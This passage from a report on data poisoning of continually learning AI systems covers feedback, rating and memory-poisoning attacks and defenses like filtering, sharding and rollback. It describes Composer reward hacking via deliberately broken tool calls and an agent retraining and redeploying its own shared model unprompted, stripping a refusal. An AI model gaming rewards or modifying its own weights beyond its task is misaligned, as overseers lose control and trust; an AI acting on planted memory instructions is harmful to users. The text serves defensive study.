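Their experiments covered both situations, with a linear layer on a pretrained image model for CIFAR-100 and a small network trained from scratch for CIFAR-10. They divided each dataset into 100 tasks and poisoned ten of them, and the verification method detected every attack. This suggests that the detector can work beyond the linear case, although the error bounds no longer apply there. The full method is also hard to scale because it stores matrices with one entry for every pair of weights. A network with a million weights would need a trillion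 entries per matrix, so a developer would have to use approximations.

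## Attacks through user feedback, production data and stored memory

An attacker who targets a commercial product often has only an ordinary account. They can send requests and react to the answers, which is enough to influence the model if the developer trains on users' reactions. Some assistants also store notes between conversations, and some agents can modify the software they run on, so their later behaviour can change even if the developer never retrains the model.

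### Products that learn from their users

Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of how its models learn from use. Besides Composer, which can get a new checkpoint every five hours, the company trains a smaller model called Tab. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

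They call this approach unusual, because most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid workers' judgements and release a new model every few months. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, say that chatbot providers often use ratings from ordinary users too, and cite OpenAI's 2025 account of why its GPT-4o model had become sycophantic. Both descriptions can be true, since a company can collect ratings every day and train on them only before a major release. False ratings would then stay in the log until the next training run. Spam filters and recommendation systems can similarly learn from the messages users report and the items they click.

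Other developers can now copy Cursor's method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. This version trains directly on these signals, without a separate model of what people prefer.

### From one false approval to a new model

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain Tab's training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

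0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show only suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

Suppose an attacker wants Tab to suggest a line of code that switches off a security check. They open a file in which Tab already makes this suggestion occasionally, and accept it. Cursor's software records the acceptance and converts it into a reward of 0.75. The next training step then includes the change

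change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of the suggestion's log-probability

A positive reward makes the suggestion more likely in similar code. Once Cursor deploys the new checkpoint, the change reaches every Tab user, including those who never saw the attacker's file.

A single click among millions has almost no effect. But most of the other clicks concern unrelated code, so they hardly counteract it. Suppose 100 honest users see the insecure line during one cycle and 10 of them accept it. Their rewards add up to

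10 × 0.75 − 90 × 0.25 = −15

so training discourages the line. With 21 false acceptances, the total becomes −15 + 21 × 0.75 = +0.75, and training encourages it. Each false acceptance cancels three honest rejections. This is a hypothetical calculation, and Cursor's real reward is more complicated, but it suggests that suggestions few people see are the easiest to corrupt.

An attacker needs more effort to give Composer false approval, because its rewards depend partly on what happens to the model's edits. Jackson and colleagues' post on Composer also describes two cases in which the model exploited the reward rules without any attacker. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the rules did not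 penalise it for code it never wrote. Cursor fixed both problems.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such cheating harder to get away with, since people trying to get work done will not reward it. This is reasonable for honest users, but an attacker would willingly reward bad work. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. A malicious employee would supply a larger share of the feedback for such a version, though the damage would reach fewer people.

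Chatbot developers often collect comparisons instead. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses one, which produces a preference pair. The developer may use these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score, by minimising

loss = −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)

where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The strength with which one pair pushes the two scores apart is 1 minus that probability. If the reward model already scores the better answer 2 points higher, an honest choice pushes with a strength of 0.12 and a false one with a strength of 0.88. The false choice is about seven times stronger because it contradicts what the model has learned. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

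### A backdoor through false preferences

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who works as an annotator. The attacker writes harmful requests that end in a secret word and always marks the more harmful answer as better. The attacker wants the chatbot to comply with any harmful request containing the word and otherwise behave safely. Harmful requests don't look out of place in this data, because developers collect them to teach the model to refuse.

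The researchers edited an existing Anthropic dataset of human preferences rather than recruiting annotators. They added the secret word to randomly chosen conversations and swapped their preferred and rejected answers. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights on the edited data.

Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to corrupt the smaller reward model. It still scored the safer answer higher in 74.5% of ordinary test pairs, but in only 42.5% of pairs whose prompts contained the secret word, down from 73.3% without poisoning. The larger reward model was about equally vulnerable.

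Getting the backdoor into the chatbot took roughly ten times as much poisoned data, about 5% of the dataset or 2,100 comparisons. At this stage, the attacker cannot choose the chatbot's answers, and the reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the chatbot produces one. If the chatbot initially complied with 1% of 212 triggered requests, one pass through the data would yield only about two harmful answers to reinforce. The attack also assumed that the developer would reuse the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning and would not check for false labels.

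A poisoning rate of 3% was enough to install a backdoor when the attacker poisoned only requests about murder, but that backdoor generalised poorly to other topics. It was also enough with two passes of reinforcement learning through the data, although the backdoor was weaker than with 5% and one pass. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model is trained on, which seems to conflict with the pretraining results of Souly and colleagues. But that 3% run also used a less thoroughly corrupted reward model, and training on the same prompt twice is not equivalent to training on two different prompts. Because the size of the dataset never changed, these experiments cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned prompts matters more.

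### Inserting false facts through ratings

An ordinary chatbot user has less control than an annotator because they can rate only the answers they get. In an attack that Hillel and colleagues found, the user gets around this limit by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then giving a positive rating whenever it chooses the false one.

A simplified model with two possible answers shows why the random choice helps. Let p be the probability of the false answer. The attacker can reward it only when it appears, which happens with probability p, and each reward raises the preference for it in proportion to 1 − p, the room left for improvement. The expected effect is therefore proportional to

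p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only 0.0099 when p is 1%, so the random choice makes each attempt about 25 times more effective.

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion weights. The table gives results for ratings that an ordinary user could supply. In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between a true or safe option and the attacker's option.

| What the attacker promotes | Test | Poisoned ratings | Share of answers favouring the attacker |
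|---|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| The animal or the false news | Open-ended | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | No clear effect |
| False claims, at a higher volume | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

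The 65% figure came from prompts in which the attacker also included the question they wanted the model to get wrong. Without that question, the model chose the false option 51% of the time, which is about what random guessing would give but still far above the 5% before the attack. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the attack.

Hillel and colleagues argue that preference training can change a model's knowledge as well as its style. Their multiple-choice results support this, but their open-ended results are much weaker. A model that picks a false statement from a list may still answer correctly when asked the question directly. Insecure code probably spread more easily because the model could already write it, and training only had to make it more common.

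The number of poisoned ratings seemed to matter more than their share. In the multiple-choice test on financial news, 100 poisoned ratings gave a 73% success rate even among 10,000 honest ones. This agrees with the pretraining study, but only for multiple choice, the easier kind of test.

Zephyr's training used KTO, which learns from positive and negative ratings without a reward model. The researchers repeated the attack with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. The effect was much smaller, with a change of about 11% in multiple choice and false claims in 5% of open-ended answers, although they describe it as comparable.

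Hillel and colleagues constructed the rating logs themselves, using honest ratings from a public dataset, and did not train a commercial chatbot. They also tested whether models follow the instruction to choose at random. Zephyr produced the false statement in 68% of attempts, the similar-sized Qwen 2.5 in 47% and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 43%. A user could therefore get false answers from GPT-5 to rate, but the test does not show that OpenAI would train on those ratings or that the training would change the model. One person could easily submit 200 ratings, but a company might notice so many similar prompts from one account.

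### What is known about Tay

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research wrote that a coordinated group had exploited a vulnerability. A spokesperson said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. These statements don't confirm that users poisoned the model, although people often cite Tay as a real case of poisoning.

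The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) noted that Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw. Tay posted some of the offensive tweets because users asked it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. It composed others itself. Those could reflect what it had learned from users that day, but an unchanged model could also have produced them in response to hostile questions.

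Tay's website offers better evidence of learning. It said "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. But the same sentence promised a more personalised experience, which Microsoft could have provided by storing information about each user.

Later accounts are more definite. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a record from a public catalogue of attacks on AI, describes Tay's conversations as training data that users skewed with a "repeat after me" function. An article in the AI Incident Database likewise describes Tay as picking up language patterns from its conversations. These accounts may be right, but there seems to be no public evidence that Tay later repeated the dictated sentences to other people. Tay is therefore only a possible case of poisoning, although users clearly abused the chatbot.

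### Poisoned notes

Many agents keep notes, such as a user's preferences or the results of earlier work, and software adds the relevant ones to later prompts:

answer = model(weights, current request + retrieved notes)

An attacker who changes an agent's stored memory can change its answers without changing the model's weights. *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the research organisation MITRE, describes how a prompt can make an agent save the attacker's instructions to its memory. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's account if the agent reads outside material. For example, an attacker could put an instruction on a web page telling the agent to remember a new bank account for a supplier, and the agent might use that account when the user pays the supplier weeks later.

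Security companies were warning about such attacks in late 2026. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia explains that a planted note, unlike an ordinary prompt injection, can affect later conversations in which the attacker has no part. Even a note that the software rarely retrieves is likely to matter eventually. One that appears in 5% of sessions has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60 independent sessions.

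Long conversations can have a similar problem without separate memory. MITRE's *Thread* covers instructions that remain in a conversation's history and affect the rest of the conversation, which may span several sessions. If several people share the conversation, the instructions can affect all of them.

Memory poisoning resembles a prompt injection that the system stores and repeats. It does not meet the strict definition of poisoning, because it changes no training data and the model learns nothing. To the user, however, the agent has learned something false. The attack is also more efficient than false ratings in one respect, because the software can copy a single note straight into the prompt, whereas a false rating is diluted by other people's ratings during training. But a note in one user's private memory affects only that user.

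### An agent that retrains its own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a coding agent that changed its own model during routine maintenance. The agent maintained an application that translated plain English into a fictional query language. The same open model powered both the agent and the application. The application initially failed every query in a held-out test.

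The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the problem. They did not mention training, but the agent had access to the model's weights and training tools and could deploy a new version. It identified the shared model as the cause, fine-tuned it and deployed the result. Future instances of the agent would also run on the changed model.

The environment strongly affected whether agents proposed fine-tuning. They were more likely to do so if they had the weights and training tools, and less likely if the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they did not reliably complete the whole process. The setup also made retraining attractive because it deliberately used a fictional language that the model did not know.

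Irregular showed that agent-initiated training can cause harm beyond the original task. The updated model could retain sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. The training also removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model.

Nobody attacked the system in Irregular's basic experiment, so it is an example of unauthorised change, not poisoning. The same behaviour could allow poisoning if the agent took its training examples from a source that outsiders can write to, such as bug reports. An attacker could then file false reports and leave the agent to select the data, train the model and release it. The attacker would need no access to the weights or the training system, though the experiment does not show how often such an attack would work.

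### How far each change spreads

| Case | What changes | Who is affected | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False ratings or acceptances | Weights | Everyone who uses the updated model | Until later training reverses it or the developer replaces the model | Restore earlier weights and remove the false feedback |
| Text that Tay repeated on request | One public reply | People who read it | Until Microsoft deletes it | Delete the post and disable the function |
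| Instructions in a conversation | The conversation's history | People who use that conversation | Until the conversation ends | Start a new conversation |
| Instructions in memory | Stored notes | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | Until someone removes the note | Delete the note and anything the agent derived from it |
| An agent's unauthorised retraining | Weights | Every service and agent that uses the model | Until someone replaces the model | Restore the original weights, if a copy exists |

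A poisoned note is usually easier to remove than a change to the weights, because a person can read it. It can still be hard to find if it looks like an ordinary preference, and deleting it does not reverse a payment or recover leaked data. The agent may also have written other notes based on it.

Deleting a false note from an agent's memory can also come too late if the developer trains on users' sessions. Suppose the note leads a coding agent to recommend an unsafe library, and users who don't know the library is unsafe accept the code. Their acceptances are genuine, but they reward a choice the attacker caused. Training on them could make the model recommend the library to people whose agents never stored the note, and deleting the note would not change the new weights.

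## Defending a model that keeps updating

A developer who trains a model on incoming data has to decide which data to trust. Poisoned data often look unusual, but clean data can too when the world changes. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual and recurring drift. A filter that rejects unfamiliar examples will reject data from an abrupt change and leave the model out of date. A filter that adjusts to gradual drift will also adjust to an attacker who shifts the data slowly, as the anomaly detector did when hostile traffic pulled its centre away from the clean data. When poisoned data look exactly like clean data from a changed world, the developer needs information from outside the stream, such as a trusted test set or a record of which account sent each example.

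### Filtering each example

Some filters measure distance. A norm filter rejects examples whose features are too large overall, and a centroid filter rejects those too far from the average of their class. The Slab defence measures position only along the line between the two class centres:

Slab score = | (μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y) |

Here x is the example, μ₊ and μ₋ are the centres of the positive and negative classes, and μ_y is the centre of the class that x is labelled as. Suppose the centres are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and two examples labelled positive arrive at (2, 3) and (−1, 0). Both are 3 units from the positive centre, so a centroid filter gives them the same score. Their Slab scores are 0 and 12, respectively. The first differs from the positive centre only in a direction that doesn't separate the classes, while the second looks like a mislabelled negative.

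In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) worked out when such filters stop an attack on a simple linear classifier. Each positive example pushes the classifier's weights in the direction of its feature vector x, and each negative example in the opposite direction. With a Slab threshold of 6, the filter accepts only positives whose first feature is between 0.5 and 3.5, and negatives between −3.5 and −0.5. Both push the first weight up, so no amount of accepted poison can reverse the classifier. With a threshold of 10, the attacker can push that weight down by submitting examples labeled positive whose first feature is −0.5. A norm filter always allows some poison in every direction, so it slows the attacker down but never stops them.

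The researchers tested the filters on tumour measurements, film reviews and two sets of images, with 10% of each stream poisoned. Slab worked best on all four. The best thresholds usually kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples, since stricter ones threw away too much of what the model needed to learn.

How well the defense worked also depended on the difficulty of the task. With one informative feature and a norm filter, an attacker who added one poisoned example for every ten clean ones could cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. With 10,000 features, the same amount of poison could almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million, because each clean example taught the model about only one feature while a poisoned example could affect them all.

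These results do not solve the problem of drift. Wang and colleagues used streams that did not drift, and they calculated the class centres from clean data that the attacker could not alter. If the data drifted, the developer would have to recalculate the centres from data that might be poisoned.

A filter can instead use the first-order rule to estimate how each example would affect the loss on a trusted test set, and reject examples that would raise it too much. This catches poison that looks normal but does damage. However, the test set goes out of date, and legitimate examples of a new pattern may then appear harmful. The filter can also miss backdoor poison, because it need not worsen the model's answers to the trusted examples.

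Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, tried a rule that needs less computation. It rejects an example if the current model gives its label a probability below 10%. In a test on handwritten digits, an attack raised the error rate on sixes and nines from 12% to 25%, and the rule prevented the entire increase. But the rule can also block correct updates. If a safe website starts to spread malware, the model will give the new, true label a low probability, and the rule will reject the example.

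Collinge and colleagues also combined a fast learner with a slow one:

combined answer = λ × fast learner's answer + (1 − λ) × slow learner's answer

The system adjusted λ to perform well on 200 trusted examples. Before an attack, λ was 0.92, so the fast learner dominated. When the attacker poisoned 17% of the data, λ gradually fell to 0.08, and it rose again once the fast learner had recovered. This works well against a short attack, but a long attack would eventually affect the slow learner too. If the trusted examples are outdated, the system could also shift weight to the slow learner when the data changes for legitimate reasons.

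### Drift detectors on deep networks

Malware analysts sometimes use a drift detector to find the most unfamiliar programs, then label those by hand and retrain the classifier on them instead of filtering them out. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies how an attacker could use this process to poison the training data. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and uploads them to a site where the developer collects samples. The analysts correctly label them harmless, and the classifier may then learn to treat the trigger as a sign that a program is harmless. The attack succeeds only if malware with the trigger fools the classifier and is not among the 500 programs that the detector sends to analysts.

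Poisoning made little difference in some of these tests. The largest trigger for Windows programs fooled a poisoned classifier 91% to 100% of the time, but it also fooled an unpoisoned one 96% to 100% of the time. Poisoning had a clearer effect with a small trigger for Android apps, which fooled the classifier about 72% of the time without poisoning and 87% with 4,000 poisoned samples.

Adding more poisoned samples sometimes made the whole attack less successful. Some of the detectors used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each program into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. Separating many poisoned samples led the autoencoder to spread them out, which moved triggered programs away from the centre of the harmless class and made them look unfamiliar. In one test on Windows programs, raising the number of poisoned samples from 100 to 1,000 increased their average distance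 from that centre from 1.15 to 2.33. This did not happen with a larger autoencoder on the same data, so developers cannot rely on it. Yang and colleagues also assumed the worst case, in which the attacker supplied every program added for retraining.

### Limiting each contributor's influence

A developer can cap how much one account contributes to an update. In the earlier example of a coding model that suggests switching off a security check, 21 false acceptances outweighed the reactions of 100 honest users. If each account counts only once per suggestion, the attacker needs 21 accounts instead of one. This barrier is weak if accounts are free, but stronger if each account needs a paid subscription or if the developer also caps groups of accounts that share a payment method. Caps also reduce the influence of honest users who know a rare subject well.

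Splitting the data can also limit an attacker's influence. The developer divides the training data into shards, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote of their answers. Suppose the vote among 50 models is 35 to 15. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its shard, so the attacker must corrupt at least ten models to force a tie. If the developer keeps all of an account's data in one shard, a single account can corrupt only one model, however much data it sends. But ten accounts may be enough to force the tie if their data go to ten different shards.

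*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies this approach to language models. The defense reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The paper also calculates how many training examples an attacker must corrupt to change any token of an answer, or to produce a particular harmful answer. However, the developer has to train and run many models, each trained on only a fraction of the data.

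Robust averaging limits the influence of extreme updates within one model. Suppose nine sources each push a weight by +1 and a hostile source pushes it by −20. The ordinary average is −1.1, so one source reverses the update. Capping each push at a size of 2 gives an average of 0.7, and the median is 1. But an attacker with six of the ten sources would control the median. The median also discards updates from honest minorities, such as two sources that use an uncommon programming language.

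As with the anomaly detector, smaller update steps slow a persistent attack but don't change where the model ends up. For example, a model might estimate an average by moving its estimate a fraction η of the way towards each new point. If 5% of points are hostile and equal 10, and the honest points all equal 0, the estimate settles around 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for any η.

Making a deep network change less can also shift an attack's damage from later tasks to earlier ones instead of reducing it. In their blurred-image experiments, Pawlak and colleagues made the penalty for changing old answers ten times stronger. The attack's damage to later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4 percentage points, but damage to earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1. This may be because the stronger penalty had preserved more of what the model had learned about the earlier tasks, leaving more for the attack to damage.

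### A guarantee against an attacker who adapts

Tests against known attacks can't show how much damage a cleverer attacker could do. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated a certificate, an upper limit on the average damage any attacker can do in the long run. The limit holds even if the attacker sees the model's whole history and uses it to choose each poisoned example.

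The method gives every state of the model a number h, which roughly measures the damage that the attacker has stored up for later. Suppose that for every state and every poisoned example the attacker could send,

current loss + expected change in h ≤ B

Adding these inequalities over many steps cancels every value of h except the first and last. If h stays within fixed limits, the difference between those two values becomes negligible when divided by the number of steps, so the average loss over many steps is at most B.

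The averaging model above gives a simple case. Let the loss be e, the distance of the estimate from 0, and let hostile points lie anywhere within 10 of 0. With η = 0.1 and 5% poison, the expected distance after one step is at most 0.9e + 0.1 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.9e + 0.05. Choosing h = 10e gives

e + 10 × (0.9e + 0.05 − e) = 0.5

So no attacker can cause an average error above 0.5, even by reacting to the model. Always sending 10 causes an average error of 0.5, so the limit is exact here. Bose and colleagues used squared error and searched by computer for the best quadratic function h.

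The guarantee depends on three assumptions: every new example has the same fixed chance of being poisoned, poisoned examples stay within known bounds, and the clean data don't drift. An attacker who registers more accounts, or holds back poisoned examples and submits them all at once, violates the first assumption. The guarantee also limits only the average, so the model could be much worse than B for a short time.

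The experiments covered estimating averages and training linear classifiers. For images, the researchers used a fixed pretrained network to produce 30 features and trained only a linear classifier on them, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They used a similar method to learn helpfulness scores for chatbot answers. In the image tests, every simulated attack did less damage than the certificates allowed. These tests measured loss on ordinary data, so the certificates don't rule out a backdoor.

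Protection can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. The method chooses the model's training settings by minimising

ordinary loss + κ × certified worst-case loss

where a larger κ favours safety. One such setting is regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero. In the averaging model, regularisation of strength 0.25 divides the final estimate by 1.25. This cuts the attacker's effect from 0.5 to 0.4, but if the true average is 10, the model estimates 8 without any attack. The cost therefore depends on the data as well as on κ.

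ServiceNow's summary for a wider audience, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, compares the paper's setting to how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are continually updated. The comparison fits the paper's motivation better than its results, because the paper leaves deep learning from human feedback to future work. Other researchers have certified neural networks against attackers who poison a fixed dataset. But *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) notes that these methods use approximations that make their certificates incomplete, so they can fail to confirm that a safe model is safe.

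### Checks before each release

A developer can test every new version and release it only if it performs well enough. Suppose a model answers 95% of 1,000 test items correctly. The standard error, which measures the typical random variation in this figure, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0069, or about 0.7 percentage points

If the developer tests each version on new items, a version as good as the last one will score at least one point lower about 15% of the time. Rejecting every update that scores at least one point lower would therefore block many good ones.

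Suppose the developer blocks a version only if it scores more than three points below the last one. An attacker who lowers true accuracy by one point per update will pass each check at least about nine times in ten. Ten such updates in a row will all get through roughly half the time, lowering accuracy from 95% to 85%. If a check stops one, the attacker can try again.

Comparing each version with the original 95% catches this, because a ten-point fall is more than seven standard errors. A larger test also helps, since with about 9,000 items even a single one-point fall would be about three standard errors.

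A fixed baseline is useful only if its test still represents the tasks the model performs. If the world changes, a legitimate update may do worse on old questions, so the developer also needs a current test from a trusted source. Its items should not come from the new training data, because the blurred-image attack escaped notice when test items came from there.

Neither comparison reveals a backdoor if the test items don't contain its trigger, because the model answers those items normally. Even if one of the 1,000 items contained the trigger, the score would fall by only 0.1 points. To detect such a backdoor, the developer would need a backdoor scanner or a monitor on the model's activations, both of which have limits.

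Delaying updates leaves time to gather more evidence about whether new data can be trusted. If a company usually identifies fraudulent accounts within three days, holding new data for a week lets it discard most of their contributions before training. A delay also makes it harder for an attacker to learn from the model's response. But the model adapts more slowly, and a week is more than 30 of Composer's five-hour cycles. Releasing a new version to a small group of users first limits the harm from obvious faults, but a backdoor may not be triggered during the trial.

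### Going back when nobody knows where the attack began

Rollback replaces the current weights with a saved version. It removes the attack completely if that version was saved before the first poisoned update, but the model also loses everything it has learned since then. If a developer keeps 30 days of versions and the poisoning began 45 days ago, every saved version may be poisoned.

A developer who knows the trigger can test the saved versions to find when the backdoor began to work, but the poisoning may have started earlier. In the customer service agents described earlier, just 20 more poisoned examples turned a backdoor that almost never worked into one that almost always did. If a continually updated model behaves similarly, the last version that passes the test could need only a few more poisoned examples before its backdoor works. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run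 this test, so the safe choice is the last version trained only on trusted data, which may be very old.

After a rollback, the developer will usually want to train on the honest data again. Doing so brings the attack back if the logs still contain enough poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that when an attacker had manipulated 1% of a training set, removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining from scratch did not undo the harm. In a set of 50,000 examples, 100 manipulated ones would remain.

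Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training examples without fully retraining the model. One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a simple backdoor when the defender had identified only 10% of the poison, but it considerably reduced accuracy and failed completely against an attack that made the model confuse two classes. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) that current methods offer little advantage over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) found that results vary with the type of attack even when the defender has identified all the poison.

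More recent results are better, but they apply to particular kinds of model. Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, worked on networks that learn from graphs, such as links between users. Their method recovered most of the lost performance even when only 5% of the manipulated data had been identified. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) studied language models that summarise text, with 10% of their data poisoned. Of the examples its detector flagged, 92.6% were poisoned, and unlearning recovered 85.3% of the models' normal behaviour. The method works only if the developer has kept the original fine-tuning data.

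Logs can also help date an attack. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces wrong answers back to the training examples that caused them, sometimes from a single wrong answer, but someone has to notice that answer first. If the developer has recorded when each example arrived, the arrival date of the earliest suspicious one is the latest the attack could have started.

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, developed a method for image classifiers whose training data are no longer available. The defender makes new examples of the suspected poison, briefly trains the model on them to strengthen the backdoor, and then moves the weights the opposite way:

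repaired weights = current weights − α × (strengthened weights − current weights)

The defender chooses the smallest α that reduces the attack's success on the new examples to 1% or less. In tests, this nearly eliminated the backdoors with little loss of accuracy. The method does not require knowing when the poisoning began, but the defender must know the trigger to imitate the poison, so it cannot remove a backdoor that nobody has found.
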